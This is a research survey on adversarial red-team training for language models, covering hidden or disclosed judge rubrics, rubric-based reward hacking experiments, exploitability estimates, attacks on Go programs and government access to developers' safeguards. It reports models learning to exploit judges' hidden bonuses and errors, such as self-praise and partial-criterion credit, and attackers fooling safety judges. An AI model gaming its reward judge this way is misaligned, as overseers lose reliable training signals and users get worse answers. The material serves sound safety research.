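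A model can lose accuracy when it is also trained to make its solutions easy to check. To address this, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) leaves solving to a separate model and trains a translator to turn that model's answer into a convincing proof. When the translator plays the sneaky prover, it has to argue for a wrong answer, and it receives the correct one so that it knows what to avoid without solving the problem. The verifier therefore practises against deception that doesn't depend on the translator's skill at mathematics.

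The paper proves that, when the verifier commits to its strategy first, a set of strategies is an equilibrium of this game if and only if three conditions hold. The helpful translator is faithful to the solver's answer, the verifier accepts valid proofs, and no sneaky translator can get a false proof accepted.

Training may stop well short of that equilibrium. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that machine-learning researchers have mainly used prover-verifier games for training. It also distinguishes a low average error from a guarantee against every prover. Kirchner and colleagues' definition of a verifiable solution covers only sneaky provers from the same model family as the helpful one, while a real attacker could use any model.

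A red-team judge could train in a similar way, on replies from two defenders, one told to be safe and the other told to write harmful replies that look safe, without being told which defender wrote each reply. But mathematics problems have answer keys, and a red-team game would need an equally reliable way to label harm. If the labels came from another model that saw only the reply, the new judge would learn to miss the same harms that model missed.

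## Whether the players know the judge's criteria

Attackers and defenders both learn from the judge's scores, so a designer has to decide how much to tell them about the criteria. One option is to leave the rubric out of their prompts while the judge keeps using it to set rewards. Another is to randomly choose which criteria count in each round, so that even a player who knows the whole rubric can't tell which parts apply. A designer can also keep a second judge out of training and use it only to check the results.

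Leaving the rubric out of the prompt does little by itself, because over many rounds the rewards reveal what the judge likes.

### How rewards reveal a hidden rubric

Suppose a judge adds 0.1 to the score of any reply that ends with a safety warning, and other differences between replies make scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.3. A single score is almost useless for detecting the warning's effect. But if half of all replies end with a warning, the difference in average score reaches three standard errors after about 320 scores. If only 1% do, it takes about 8,200 scores. Reinforcement learning has a similar effect to this comparison without calculating it explicitly, and a single training step often uses several hundred replies.

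Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted a hidden preference in the judge to test how quickly a model would find it. The judge scored each reply against a rubric and added a bonus of 0.5 if the reply had some irrelevant feature: particular words, a blessing, praise for itself or a fixed layout. The model in training, Qwen3-4B, received only its scores. The eight runs covered four features and two sets of tasks. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of them, starting between step 68 and step 478.

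The model was slower to exploit features that rarely appeared in its good replies. Early in training, the odds of a reply having the feature were a little over half as high for successful replies as for unsuccessful ones in the two slowest runs, and about equal in the three fastest. In the two runs without any exploitation, Wang and colleagues suspect that the feature was too rare for the model to find in time. A hidden criterion can therefore go undiscovered for a while if the behaviour it rewards is unusual, but a designer can't count on that. Exploitation also made the model worse at following instructions. The model that had learned to praise itself scored 23.7 on a test of this ability, compared with 33.3 for a model trained without the bonus.

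### Checking with a judge kept out of training

A model can't learn the habits of a judge whose scores it never receives, so that judge can show how far the model has learned the training judge's mistakes. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. The training judge was either GPT-4o-mini, which is cheap and makes many mistakes, or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, a panel of three leading models scored the same replies on the same rubrics. The table shows how many of the criteria newly credited by the training judge were rejected by all three panel members.

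| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weaker judge, the model was mostly learning to get credit it didn't deserve. In a third of all false credits, the judge accepted a reply that met only one part of a criterion with several parts. On HealthBench, a separate collection of medical conversations, the model trained by GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

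Mahmoud and colleagues also measured how far the model behaved as if it had read the rubric, which it never saw in training. For a question $x$ with rubric $C$, they put the rubric in the model's instructions, sampled replies $o$, and compared the average log-probability per token, $\ell$, with and without the rubric:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(o \mid x) - \ell(o \mid x, C)\big].$$

This gap is normally negative, and it approaches zero as the model starts writing the same replies without the rubric as with it. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the gap kept closing until the end of training. With GPT-4o-mini, it stopped closing partway through while the judge's scores kept rising, so the model seems to have learned the rubric first and then the judge's errors.

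Comparing two judges before training doesn't show how reliable either will be once a model trains against it. In *ARES* (2026), a method for finding and repairing weaknesses, a second model rescored 100 exchanges and agreed with the judge on 98% of the safe labels and 97% of the unsafe ones. That agreement is reassuring in *ARES* because the judge is only used to find weaknesses. But a model that trains against a judge moves towards the cases the judge gets wrong. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel on about 92% of criteria before training, yet the panel rejected between 15% and 28% of the criteria the model newly credited.

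### Announced checks and secret ones

Economists have studied a similar problem in exams, tax audits and speed traps. In *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test*, Lazear (2004) asks whether a teacher should say what will be on the test. Suppose a judge has ten criteria, checks three of them and pays 1 for each of those three that a player meets. If the judge announces the three, a player meets them as long as each costs it less than 1, and ignores the other seven. If the judge keeps them secret, each criterion has a 30% chance of counting, so meeting it is worth 0.3 on average. The player meets all ten if each costs less than 0.3, and otherwise meets none.

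| Cost of meeting one criterion | Criteria met if announced | Criteria met if secret |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0 | 0 |

In general, if the judge checks $m$ of $n$ criteria and pays $K$ for each, secrecy is better when the cost is below $Km/n$, and disclosure is better when it is between $Km/n$ and $K$. Secrecy therefore works when the cost is low, the judge checks many of the criteria, or the payment is high. If players' costs differ, the designer has to weigh the players against each other. When some have a cost of 0.2 and the rest 0.5, secrecy brings more effort on average only if more than 30% of them have the lower cost.

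A judge can also announce a shortlist of criteria that it may check. A player with a cost of 0.4 per criterion meets three criteria if it knows which ones count, and none if it knows nothing. If the judge says that the three checks will come from a particular seven, meeting each of those is worth 3/7, or about 0.43. This is more than the cost, so the player meets all seven. Lazear gives the real example of the California Highway Patrol, which announced over the July 4 weekend in 2004 that it was singling out 250 miles of one interstate to look for drunk drivers.

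The secret column applies to a model in training only if the judge keeps redrawing which three criteria count. If the same three count in every round, the model learns that the other seven don't affect its reward and ends up behaving as if the judge had announced the three. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) found the same difference in simulations of people who adjust their behaviour to a classifier, a rule that sorts them into accepted and rejected. Hiding a single fixed classifier stopped helping once people had pooled 100 observations of its decisions. With a random mixture of classifiers, people couldn't tell which one they would face even when they knew the whole mixture.

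### Random criteria and risk

In Lazear's model, the player finds all ten criteria equally hard. If some are easier, a player may concentrate on those. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, study an agent who has two tasks and finds one easier. The agent knows which one, but the employer doesn't and wants effort on both. The paper shows that if the pay for each task is fixed and public, the employer can't get both the agents who find the first task easier and those who find the second easier to work on both tasks, even by offering a choice of contracts.

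Suppose an agent has ten hours to work and can produce 1.2 units an hour on task A or 1 unit an hour on task B. If every unit pays 0.5, the agent spends all ten hours on A and earns 6. Now suppose a coin toss, made after the work is done, decides which task pays 1 per unit and which pays nothing. Spending all ten hours on A still earns 6 on average, but half the time it earns nothing. If the agent's satisfaction grows with the square root of its pay, it does best by spending about 5.5 hours on A and 4.5 on B.

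The agent balances its effort to protect itself against the coin toss, so the method depends on the agent being averse to risk. It also costs the employer more, because a risk-averse agent needs higher pay to accept the risk. Ederer and colleagues prove that some public contract does better than any random one if the agent is not risk-averse enough or has no private knowledge of the tasks, or if the employer doesn't care enough about balance.

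Standard reinforcement learning maximises average reward, so it does not penalise risk. In the example, a model trained this way would still learn to put all ten hours into A. If random criteria help a model, they must do so in some other way.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tested random criteria directly by removing a random 30% or 50% of the criteria from each rubric at each training step. They used the same subset for every reply to the same question so that the scores stayed comparable. GPT-4o-mini set the rewards, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was not used in training, judged the results on questions from other collections. The table shows the average score Claude gave late in training, between steps 400 and 600.

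| Model and subject | Full rubric | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, medical | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, medical | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, medical | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

In most cases, dropout reduced the decline but didn't stop it. In science, the 8B model fell 21.5 points from its peak with the full rubric and 16.4 points with half of it dropped. Each condition had only one run, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. Dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none.

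When criteria are dropped at random, a shortcut still raises the score on average. Suppose two replies each score 4 points above the others, one by exploiting a single criterion and one by gaining a point on each of four. If each criterion independently has an even chance of counting, both replies lead by 2 points on average. But the first leads by either 4 points or nothing, so its lead has a standard deviation of 2, compared with 1 for the second. Yang and colleagues suggest, as an intuition they haven't established, that this extra noise slows the learning of shortcuts.

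Duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria cover the same thing and each has an even chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only one time in eight, and the shortcut still works the rest of the time. Dropping similar criteria together raises that to one time in two, and it improved the results further in both subjects and at every model size.

### Why cheap criteria attract a player

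Whether a player reads the rubric or infers it from rewards, it will look for easy points. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes this to the usual practice of summing rubric points. If a correct decision about whether a patient needs an ambulance earns the same as a reminder to drink water, a model can make up for missing the decision by adding reminders. The paper describes training Qwen3-4B on medical questions with a summed rubric, then measuring rubric coverage, the kind of score that training had optimised, and appropriateness, a score based on doctor-written criteria that were not used in training.

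| Qwen3-4B | Rubric coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Criteria summed | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Criteria grouped, with failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 |

The model trained on the summed rubric answered the one-sentence prompt "My baby has a fever" with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for the case. The paper's remedy, shown in the last row, gives credit for a group of related criteria only if the reply meets all of them. Each group also has a failure clause, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels its credit. Suppose a group has three criteria worth one point each, and the model meets the first two with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Meeting the third then adds 3 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.27 points on average, instead of 1 under the summed rubric, so meeting an easy criterion adds little while the model still usually fails a hard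 one.

Grouping the criteria, without rewording them, recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Even the full method left the model well below where it started, so better ways of adding up the scores solve only part of the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues point to what the criteria leave out. In their rubrics, 90% of the weight rewarded a reply for including something and less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted material. The panel preferred the model trained by the stronger judge on 85.8% of medical questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it did not. Keeping the rubric secret would not have helped, because the model never saw it.

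### When hiding a rule makes the judge less accurate

Hiding a rule can also hurt the side that hides it. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, study a bank that decides who gets a loan when applicants can improve their scores at a cost. Write $f$ for the bank's rule and $\hat f$ for what applicants believe it to be. The price of opacity is the bank's error rate when applicants respond to their belief, minus its error rate when they respond to the real rule:

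$$\text{price of opacity} = \text{err}(f, \hat f) - \text{err}(f, f).$$

Suppose applicants with a true score of at least 50 will repay, and anyone can inflate their score by up to 20 points. The bank expects this and sets the cutoff at 70. If applicants know the cutoff, those with a true score of 50 or more can reach it and nobody else can, so the bank makes no mistakes. If the bank hides the cutoff and applicants think it is 65, those below 65 aim for 65, and those between 65 and 70 do nothing because they think they already qualify. The bank then rejects every good applicant between 50 and 70, although they misjudged the cutoff by only five points.

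The bank sets a strict bar because it expects everyone to respond to it, and applicants can't respond correctly if the bar is hidden. How much harm this does also depends on whether applicants guess too high or too low. If they think the bar is 75, only those between 50 and 55 give up, and the rest pass.

Hiding the rule can also correct some of the bank's mistakes, so the price can be negative. But it can only correct mistakes that the bank would have made with a public rule, and those affect a share $\text{err}(f,f)$ of applicants. If hiding the rule changes the decision for a share $e$ of applicants, it corrects mistakes for at most a share $\text{err}(f,f)$ and creates new mistakes for the rest of that group. The price is therefore at least $e - 2\,\text{err}(f,f)$, and it must be positive when $e$ is more than twice $\text{err}(f,f)$.

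In a simulation by Ghalme and colleagues, hiding the rule added about 0.5 to the decision-maker's error rate when each applicant had seen only a few past decisions. The added error levelled off at about 0.3 after applicants had seen 100 decisions, even though their estimates of the rule were by then almost exact. On 20,222 real loan applications, the added error fell from about 9 percentage points to 4 as the number of decisions each applicant had seen grew to 4,096. A changing rule adds to the problem, because people respond to the old one. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) finds that hiding the current rule from people who respond this way multiplies the bound on how many mistakes the decision-maker makes. A developer that often updates its judge may see a similar effect if the defender has adapted to the old version.

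Full disclosure isn't always best either. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) gives an example where scores are spread evenly from 0 to 2, people above 1.9 are qualified, and the bar is at 2. Passing is worth 1, and the effort of raising a score equals the distance moved. If everyone knows the bar, everyone above 1 moves up to it, and the rule is right about only 55% of people. If people instead know only that the bar is at 1.8 or 2, and think 1.8 is 90% likely, going all the way to 2 adds only a 10% chance of passing. That is worth the effort only for the qualified people, those above 1.9, so the rule makes no mistakes.

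The example works because people misjudge the odds, when in fact the bar is always at 2. After enough attempts they would find this out, as would a model in training. Lazear's shortlist holds up better because the judge actually draws from it each time. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026) also finds that complete opacity doesn't always benefit whoever runs the system, and suggests that regulators limit ambiguity without banning it.

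### What the criteria are worth to an attacker and a defender

A real attacker wants a particular harm and doesn't care how a judge would score it. An attacker in a red-team game gets its reward from the judge, so it can learn from the criteria how to win without causing any harm. *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (Liu, Kemik and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this happened while training an attacker against the safeguards of a bank's AI system. In one task, the attacker had to slip a given piece of personal data past a detector. If it left the data out or changed a digit, the detector had nothing to find, which looked the same as missing the data. In other tasks, the judge credited the attacker with reaching its goal when the system broke an unrelated rule.

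Suppose 2% of attempts cause a real failure and another 3% earn a reward through scoring errors. The measured success rate is then 5%, and three fifths of the rewarded attempts teach the attacker to fool the judge. A defender that trains on the rewarded attacks also practices much of the time against attacks that never worked. The bank's researchers therefore give no reward when the required data is missing, and they treat an empty reply or an unreadable score as a failed attack. They add that a scoring error doesn't prove the attacker learned to exploit it, since some false wins are luck.

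Wang and colleagues' experiment suggests that attackers may find such errors without seeing the criteria, but knowing the criteria should speed up the search. GPT-Red has an opportunity to find these errors because it can get feedback from judge models while it drafts, though automatic checks on its final attacks limit that opportunity. A sensible compromise is to tell the attacker what counts as the harm, which a real attacker would know, but not how the judge detects it.

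A defender has more need of the criteria, because it has to know where the line lies. Suppose it chooses a level of detail $d$ between 0 and 1. It scores $d$ if it stays within the judge's limit and −1 if it goes over. If it knows that the limit is 0.7, it answers at 0.7. If it knows only that the limit is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, its average score is

$$d(1-d) - d = -d^2,$$

so it does best by refusing. If it learns that the limit is somewhere between 0.6 and 0.8, it answers at 0.6 and gives up only 0.1 compared with knowing the limit exactly. A rough statement of the rule thus gives the defender most of the benefit.

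On common topics, the defender gets thousands of scores and can learn from them which responses are acceptable. On rare topics it may get only a few, so a written rule should help most there. The rule should state what the defender's developer intends, and it doesn't need to describe the judge's errors, such as giving too much credit for a safety warning.

### Self-RedTeam with a different judge

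Self-RedTeam uses WildGuard both to provide rewards and to score several of the tests, so the defender might have learned the quirks of WildGuard's scoring instead of becoming safer. Liu and colleagues give three reasons to think this didn't happen.

The defender also improved according to other judges. A classifier from HarmBench scored the PAIR attacks and those of AutoDAN, another automated attacker, and GPT-4o scored X-Teaming, so the lower success rates of these attacks don't depend on WildGuard. Four of the benchmarks also come with their own labels and don't rely on a guard model. Liu and colleagues say that the defender improved on all four, but Llama's refusal rate on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, fell from 97.1% to 95.8%. A label on a prompt also doesn't settle whether a reply is a refusal, so something still has to judge the replies.

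The most direct evidence comes from an experiment in which Liu and colleagues replaced the judge with Qwen3Guard, a newer model from a different family. They retrained Qwen2.5-7B with the new judge's rewards and ran the same tests. The table gives some of the results in percent.

| Test | Original | Trained with WildGuard | Trained with Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful disguised attacks, WildJailbreak | 86.4 | 48.9 | 44.1 |
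| Successful disguised attacks, HarmBench | 27.8 | 16.1 | 14.2 |
| Benign WildJailbreak prompts answered | 99.2 | 97.9 | 97.6 |
| Benign XSTest prompts answered | 94.8 | 96.0 | 94.9 |

The defender trained with Qwen3Guard did better on eight of the eleven safety measures and tied on one. The two on which it did worse both measure willingness to answer benign prompts, so part of the change may come from refusing slightly more often. If the defender trained on WildGuard's rewards had overfitted to WildGuard, it should have had an advantage where WildGuard did the scoring. It did worse there, which is good evidence against severe overfitting. Mild overfitting is harder to rule out, because Qwen3Guard is the more capable judge, and better training could hide a small advantage for the other defender.

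A fuller test would score both defenders with both judges. The *MAGIC* tests described earlier come close to this because they used Qwen3Guard as the judge. In those tests, Self-RedTeam reduced the success rate of disguised WildJailbreak attacks on the 7B model by 37%, compared with 43% in Liu and colleagues' own tests. Mild overfitting to WildGuard could produce a difference of that size, but so could differences in how the two papers ran their tests.

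## Measuring exploitability when the information changes

Replacing the judge tests whether a low attack success rate depends on the judge, but the rate also depends on who attacks. Exploitability removes the dependence on the attacker by assuming the best possible one. Researchers have to estimate it because nobody can calculate that attacker's strategy against a language model. Two-player no-limit poker has about $10^{160}$ decision points, and a conversation of a few hundred words could go in far more ways.

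### Training an attacker against a frozen defender

The usual method has four steps:

1. Freeze the defender so that its weights stop changing.
2. Train a new attacker against it. The attacker may use extra help in training, such as the defender's token probabilities, but the strategy it ends up with may use only what the information structure lets it see.
3. Repeat with other starting points and training methods, and keep the strongest attacker.
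4. Measure that attacker's payoff on goals it has not met before.

If $\hat\sigma_A$ is the attacker's final strategy, then

$$\max_{\sigma_A} u(\sigma_A, \sigma_D) - v \;\ge\; u(\hat\sigma_A, \sigma_D) - v,$$

so the estimate is a lower bound. The value $v$ is also unknown for a language model, but it is the same for all defenders that play under the same information structure. The difference between two defenders' exploitability is therefore the difference between their best-responding attackers' payoffs, and a developer can compare them without knowing $v$.

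The bound's closeness to the true value depends on the attacker. In two small games where the exact answer is known, the neural networks that Timbers and colleagues trained found 86% to 97% of it. In a larger poker game, the networks found only 69% of what a player who always calls could lose. In chess, their attacker learned to beat an early version of a program but not later ones, probably because it never won a game against them and so had nothing to learn from. A result of zero can therefore mean that the search failed.

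*Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) guards against this by training three attackers with different methods and reporting the best. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), a study of the bluffing game Liar's Poker, trains a separate attacker for each seat at the table. The same approach is available for language models in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, which includes a mode that freezes the defender and trains only the attacker.

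Sometimes the defender is too slow to train against. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) had this problem and attacked a faster imitation of its program instead. The imitation was almost certainly easier to exploit than the original, so the result was not a lower bound on the original's exploitability.

### Why the success rate during self-play is a poor guide

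The success rate during self-play is the current attacker's payoff, and that attacker may be far from a best response. Suppose the attacker in the covering game always takes route B, and the defender learns to cover B every time. The attacker's payoff falls to zero. A new attacker would take A and get 2 every time, so the defender's exploitability is 2 − 2/3 = 4/3.

Even an attacker at equilibrium can miss most of a defender's weakness, because it plays safely instead of looking for the defender's mistakes. In one of Timbers and colleagues' small poker games, a player very close to equilibrium won only 30% as much from a weak opponent as a best response could have.

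The attack success rate may also fall because the attacker has stopped improving, so *Peer Pressure* (2026), which trains models to hide and detect security flaws in code, measures progress against past opponents and an attacker kept out of training. In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), one opening appeared in 83% to 88% of attacks late in training, so the success rate mostly measured how well the defender handled that opening. In a controlled self-play experiment with an attacker other than GPT-Red, Wallace and colleagues saw the success rate dip whenever the defender learned to resist one strategy, then recover when the attacker found another, so a developer who stopped at a dip would have thought the defender safer than it was.

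The attack success rate can stay nearly flat even when the attacker and defender both change a lot. In *AgentSafeEvo* (2026), the initial attacker succeeded 55.8% of the time against the initial defender, and the final attacker succeeded 49.8% of the time against the final defender. The final attacker succeeded 92.6% of the time against the initial defender, so the defender's training cut that attacker's success rate by almost 43 percentage points.

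### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

The best-known use of a frozen opponent is against KataGo, a program that plays Go far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained adversaries that could run KataGo's network on any position but not read its weights. The adversaries first practised against older versions of KataGo and versions that searched fewer moves, because an untrained adversary would have lost almost every game against the full program.

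One adversary beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. It won by tricking KataGo into passing too early, and its training took 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's. After the researchers blocked that trick, another adversary learned to lure KataGo into losing a large ring of stones. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength, and its training took less than 14% as much computation as KataGo's. Both adversaries lost to human amateurs. They had learned to exploit mistakes that KataGo's self-play had never corrected.

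In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested three defences. In one, KataGo's developer had added examples of the ring attack to its training. This stopped the original adversary, but a new adversary won 91% of games with a different trick. Another defence, a program built on a different kind of neural network, lost 78% of games to a version of the ring attack.

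The remaining defence alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. KataGo quickly learned to beat each adversary in more than 95% of games. A new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train the final version of KataGo, then won 81% of games against that version. Someone who looked only at the training results would have estimated that KataGo lost fewer than 5% of games.

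The nine rounds did make KataGo harder to beat. The new adversary won only 4% of games when KataGo searched eight times as many positions per move. But the last adversary from the training rounds still won 42% of games when KataGo searched far more deeply than that.

Three of the intermediate versions had also looked unusually robust because the adversaries trained against them did badly, but the last adversary beat all three. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier adversaries had got stuck. This is the main danger in treating a lower bound on exploitability as the true value.

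### A cross-information table

The best response in the covering game is easy to calculate exactly, so the game can show what happens when a defender trains against an attacker with one amount of information and then meets an attacker with a different amount. By the formula derived earlier, a defender should cover A with probability 2/3, 8/9 or 1 when the attacker's signal is right with probability 0.5, 0.8 or 1, respectively. Each cell below gives the defender's loss to a best-responding attacker, with the defender's exploitability in brackets.

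| Defender prepared for a signal of | Meets 0.5 | Meets 0.8 | Meets 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (covers A 2/3 of the time) | 0.667 (0) | 1.067 (0.178) | 1.333 (0.333) |
| 0.8 (covers A 8/9 of the time) | 0.889 (0.222) | 0.889 (0) | 1.111 (0.111) |
| 1 (always covers A) | 1 (0.333) | 1 (0.111) | 1 (0) |

A defender prepared for an attacker with no information expects to lose 0.667, but loses twice that if the attacker sees everything. A defender prepared for a fully informed attacker expects to lose 1 and never loses more. Overestimating the attacker's information is therefore less harmful than underestimating it if the developer cares about the largest loss or about losses it didn't expect.

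By some measures, it is no better than the opposite mistake. Against an uninformed attacker, the defender that always covers A loses 0.333 more than it needs to, the same excess loss as the opposite mistake causes. Preparing for a signal of 0.8 and meeting 0.5 adds slightly more loss than the reverse. In a language model, this kind of loss might appear as needless refusals.

In any zero-sum game, a best-responding attacker gains nothing by seeing less, so a defender's loss to a well-informed attacker is an upper bound on its loss to a less informed one. A loss estimated with a trained attacker is not guaranteed to be an upper bound, because that attacker may not have found the best response.

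A developer who doesn't know what attackers will see can also choose a compromise. If the defender covers A with probability $q \ge 2/3$, it loses $q - 2/3$ more than necessary to an uninformed attacker and $1 - q$ more than necessary to a fully informed one. These excess losses are equal at $q = 5/6$, where the defender never loses more than 0.167 beyond what is necessary, whatever the signal's accuracy.

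### Choosing what each defender sees

In the table, only the attacker's view changes. In *Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag* (Frost, Amir and Bopardikar, 2026), the defence chooses what its own agents see. Attackers move across a map towards flags, and defenders try to intercept them. All the defenders follow one fixed rule, such as heading for the nearest attacker. The attackers can choose from three rules and always see the whole map.

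Before play starts, the defence may hide parts of the map from each defender. The choice for the whole team is called a visibility profile. Each defender's view must be connected and include that defender's starting point, at least one flag and at least one attacker's starting point. With two defenders and 200 locations, there are up to $2^{400}$ profiles, far too many to list.

Frost and colleagues instead used double oracle, a method that starts with a small game in which the defence has only the full view and the attackers have one rule. It solves that game, looks for each side's best response to the solution, adds both responses to the game and solves it again, repeating until new profiles stop helping. Finding the attackers' best response is easy because there are only three rules to try. For the defence, a neural network learns to build a profile by removing one location at a time.

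The table shows the average number of flags captured, out of a possible two, over ten random starting arrangements on street maps.

| Defenders' rule and map | Full view | Random profiles | Profiles from double oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chase nearest attacker, 100 locations | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| Patrol near the flags, 100 locations | 1.30 | 1.28 | 0.60 |
| Patrol near the flags, 200 locations | 1.40 | 1.49 | 0.65 |

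In one arrangement on the larger map, captures fell from two to none. The reason was easy to see on a small grid, where a defender that couldn't see an attacker stayed where it was. Hiding the attacker at the right moment therefore kept the defender in a good position to intercept it.

This is consistent with the result that a player in a zero-sum game never does worse by seeing more. A defender free to choose any strategy could have waited in the same place while seeing the whole map. These defenders had to follow a fixed rule, so only a change in what they saw could change their behaviour. Language models also use information imperfectly, so hiding something from one could help for a similar reason, but more training might achieve the same thing without hiding anything.

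The results also depend heavily on the three attacking rules. When a new rule entered the game, it immediately became the attackers' most common choice, which suggests the profiles had overfitted to the existing rules. Frost and colleagues didn't test the final profiles against other attackers. A score of zero captures is therefore an equilibrium result only for this small set of rules, and a newly trained attacker might do much better, as happened in Go.

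### An experiment to isolate what players see

Comparing published red-team games can't show the effect of each information channel, because the games also differ in their models, rewards and training. A factorial experiment would keep those fixed and switch the channels on and off in every combination. The five channels described at the start would give 32 conditions, so a first experiment might use only three channels, which give eight conditions: whether the attacker reads the defender's reasoning, whether the defender sees earlier turns, and whether both players see the rubric.

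1. Train several defenders in each condition, from the same starting model and with the same seeds, number of queries and amount of computation.
2. Freeze every defender and test it in all eight conditions, including those it didn't train in.
3. Run the attackers saved from each condition against every defender that can face them, then train new attackers for each pairing and keep the strongest.
4. Score everything with one judge that took no part in training and sees the full record. Include benign prompts so that refusing everything doesn't count as success.

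When a channel is off, unrelated text of the same length should replace it, because prompt length alone can change a model's behaviour. With three defenders per condition and three new attackers per pairing, the experiment would need 24 × 8 × 3 = 576 attacker training runs. That would take a lot of compute, but small models would be enough for a first test.

Testing each defender with a channel both on and off separates what the channel teaches in training from what it adds during play. The design also shows whether channels interact. If $L_{11}$ is the defender's loss with two channels open, $L_{10}$ and $L_{01}$ the losses with one open and $L_{00}$ the loss with neither, the interaction is

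$$L_{11} - L_{10} - L_{01} + L_{00}.$$

For example, seeing earlier turns might help a defender less when the attacker can read its reasoning and learn which turns made it suspicious.

### How close published studies come

The nearest published test is *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), which varied the defender's memory and the attacker's instructions while keeping the models and scoring the same. The attacker, Claude Opus 4.6, had up to 15 attempts at each task. It was told either that every attempt would start a new session or that the conversation would continue. Each cell gives the attacker's success rate over 54 trials.

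| Attacker's instructions | Defender forgets earlier attempts | Defender remembers them |
|---|---|---|
| Each attempt is a new session | 57.4% | 31.5% |
| The conversation continues | 3.7% | 14.8% |

The attacker did worse against the defender with memory when its instructions described that defender correctly than when they described it incorrectly. An evaluator who used only the correct instructions would have reported 14.8%, although the same attacker could reach 31.5%. The figures in the top row are the better lower bounds, and they suggest that memory cut the attacker's success by about 26 percentage points.

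Most of that reduction came from one of the three tasks, extracting action items from meeting notes, where successful attacks fell from 13 of 18 to 1 of 18. They fell only from 13 to 11 on the password-protection task and stayed at 5 on the paper-review task. Memory may help mainly when repeated attempts look suspicious when seen together.

Jain and colleagues also varied the attacker's memory. Attackers succeeded in 13 of 36 trials when they could see their earlier attempts and the replies, and in none when they could see neither. This effect is much larger than the one Bayoumi and colleagues found when they hid only the replies. But an attacker that can't see its own attempts may keep repeating them, so the comparison doesn't show how much seeing the replies helped.

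None of these models was trained during the experiment, so the results concern information during play. Wallace and colleagues varied information in training by giving query access to some frozen attackers but not others. They compared the resulting defenders on a common set of tests instead of against attackers from each condition. La Malfa and colleagues varied what the defender sees in their theory of mosaic attacks, but not in their experiments. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) tested one defence against attackers with different amounts of information, from outsiders to a fully informed insider.

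*DARWIN* (2026) has already implemented the cross-testing part of the design. It ran every saved attacker against every saved version of a guard model, with up to 60 queries per attack. These attackers and guards came from different stages of training, but the same method could compare players trained with different information.

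## Access and realism in red-team exercises

In most of the experiments so far, one research team ran both sides of the game and decided what each could see. When outsiders test a company's product, they have to negotiate access with the developer. The developer has secrets to protect, and the testers have to decide whether to imitate a real attacker or look for as many flaws as possible.

### What government testers received

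The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that test models under voluntary agreements with developers. OpenAI described this arrangement in September 2025 in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI*, which mostly concerns its safeguards against biological misuse. Anthropic published *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* the same month, about the testing of its Constitutional Classifiers, which detect and block jailbreaks.

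| Kind of access | OpenAI, to the UK institute | Anthropic, to both institutes |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards before release | Non-public prototypes | Early versions of the classifiers |
| Models with less protection | "Helpful-only" variants with certain guardrails removed | Versions ranging from no protection to full protection |
| Documents | Internal policy on biological misuse and details of the safeguards' design | Safeguard architecture, known vulnerabilities, prohibited requests and evaluation criteria |
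| Feedback during an attack | The chain of thought of the safety monitors | Classifier scores in real time |

OpenAI also turned off account bans and some of its safeguards during testing. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that both companies provided non-public tools and details of their safeguards.

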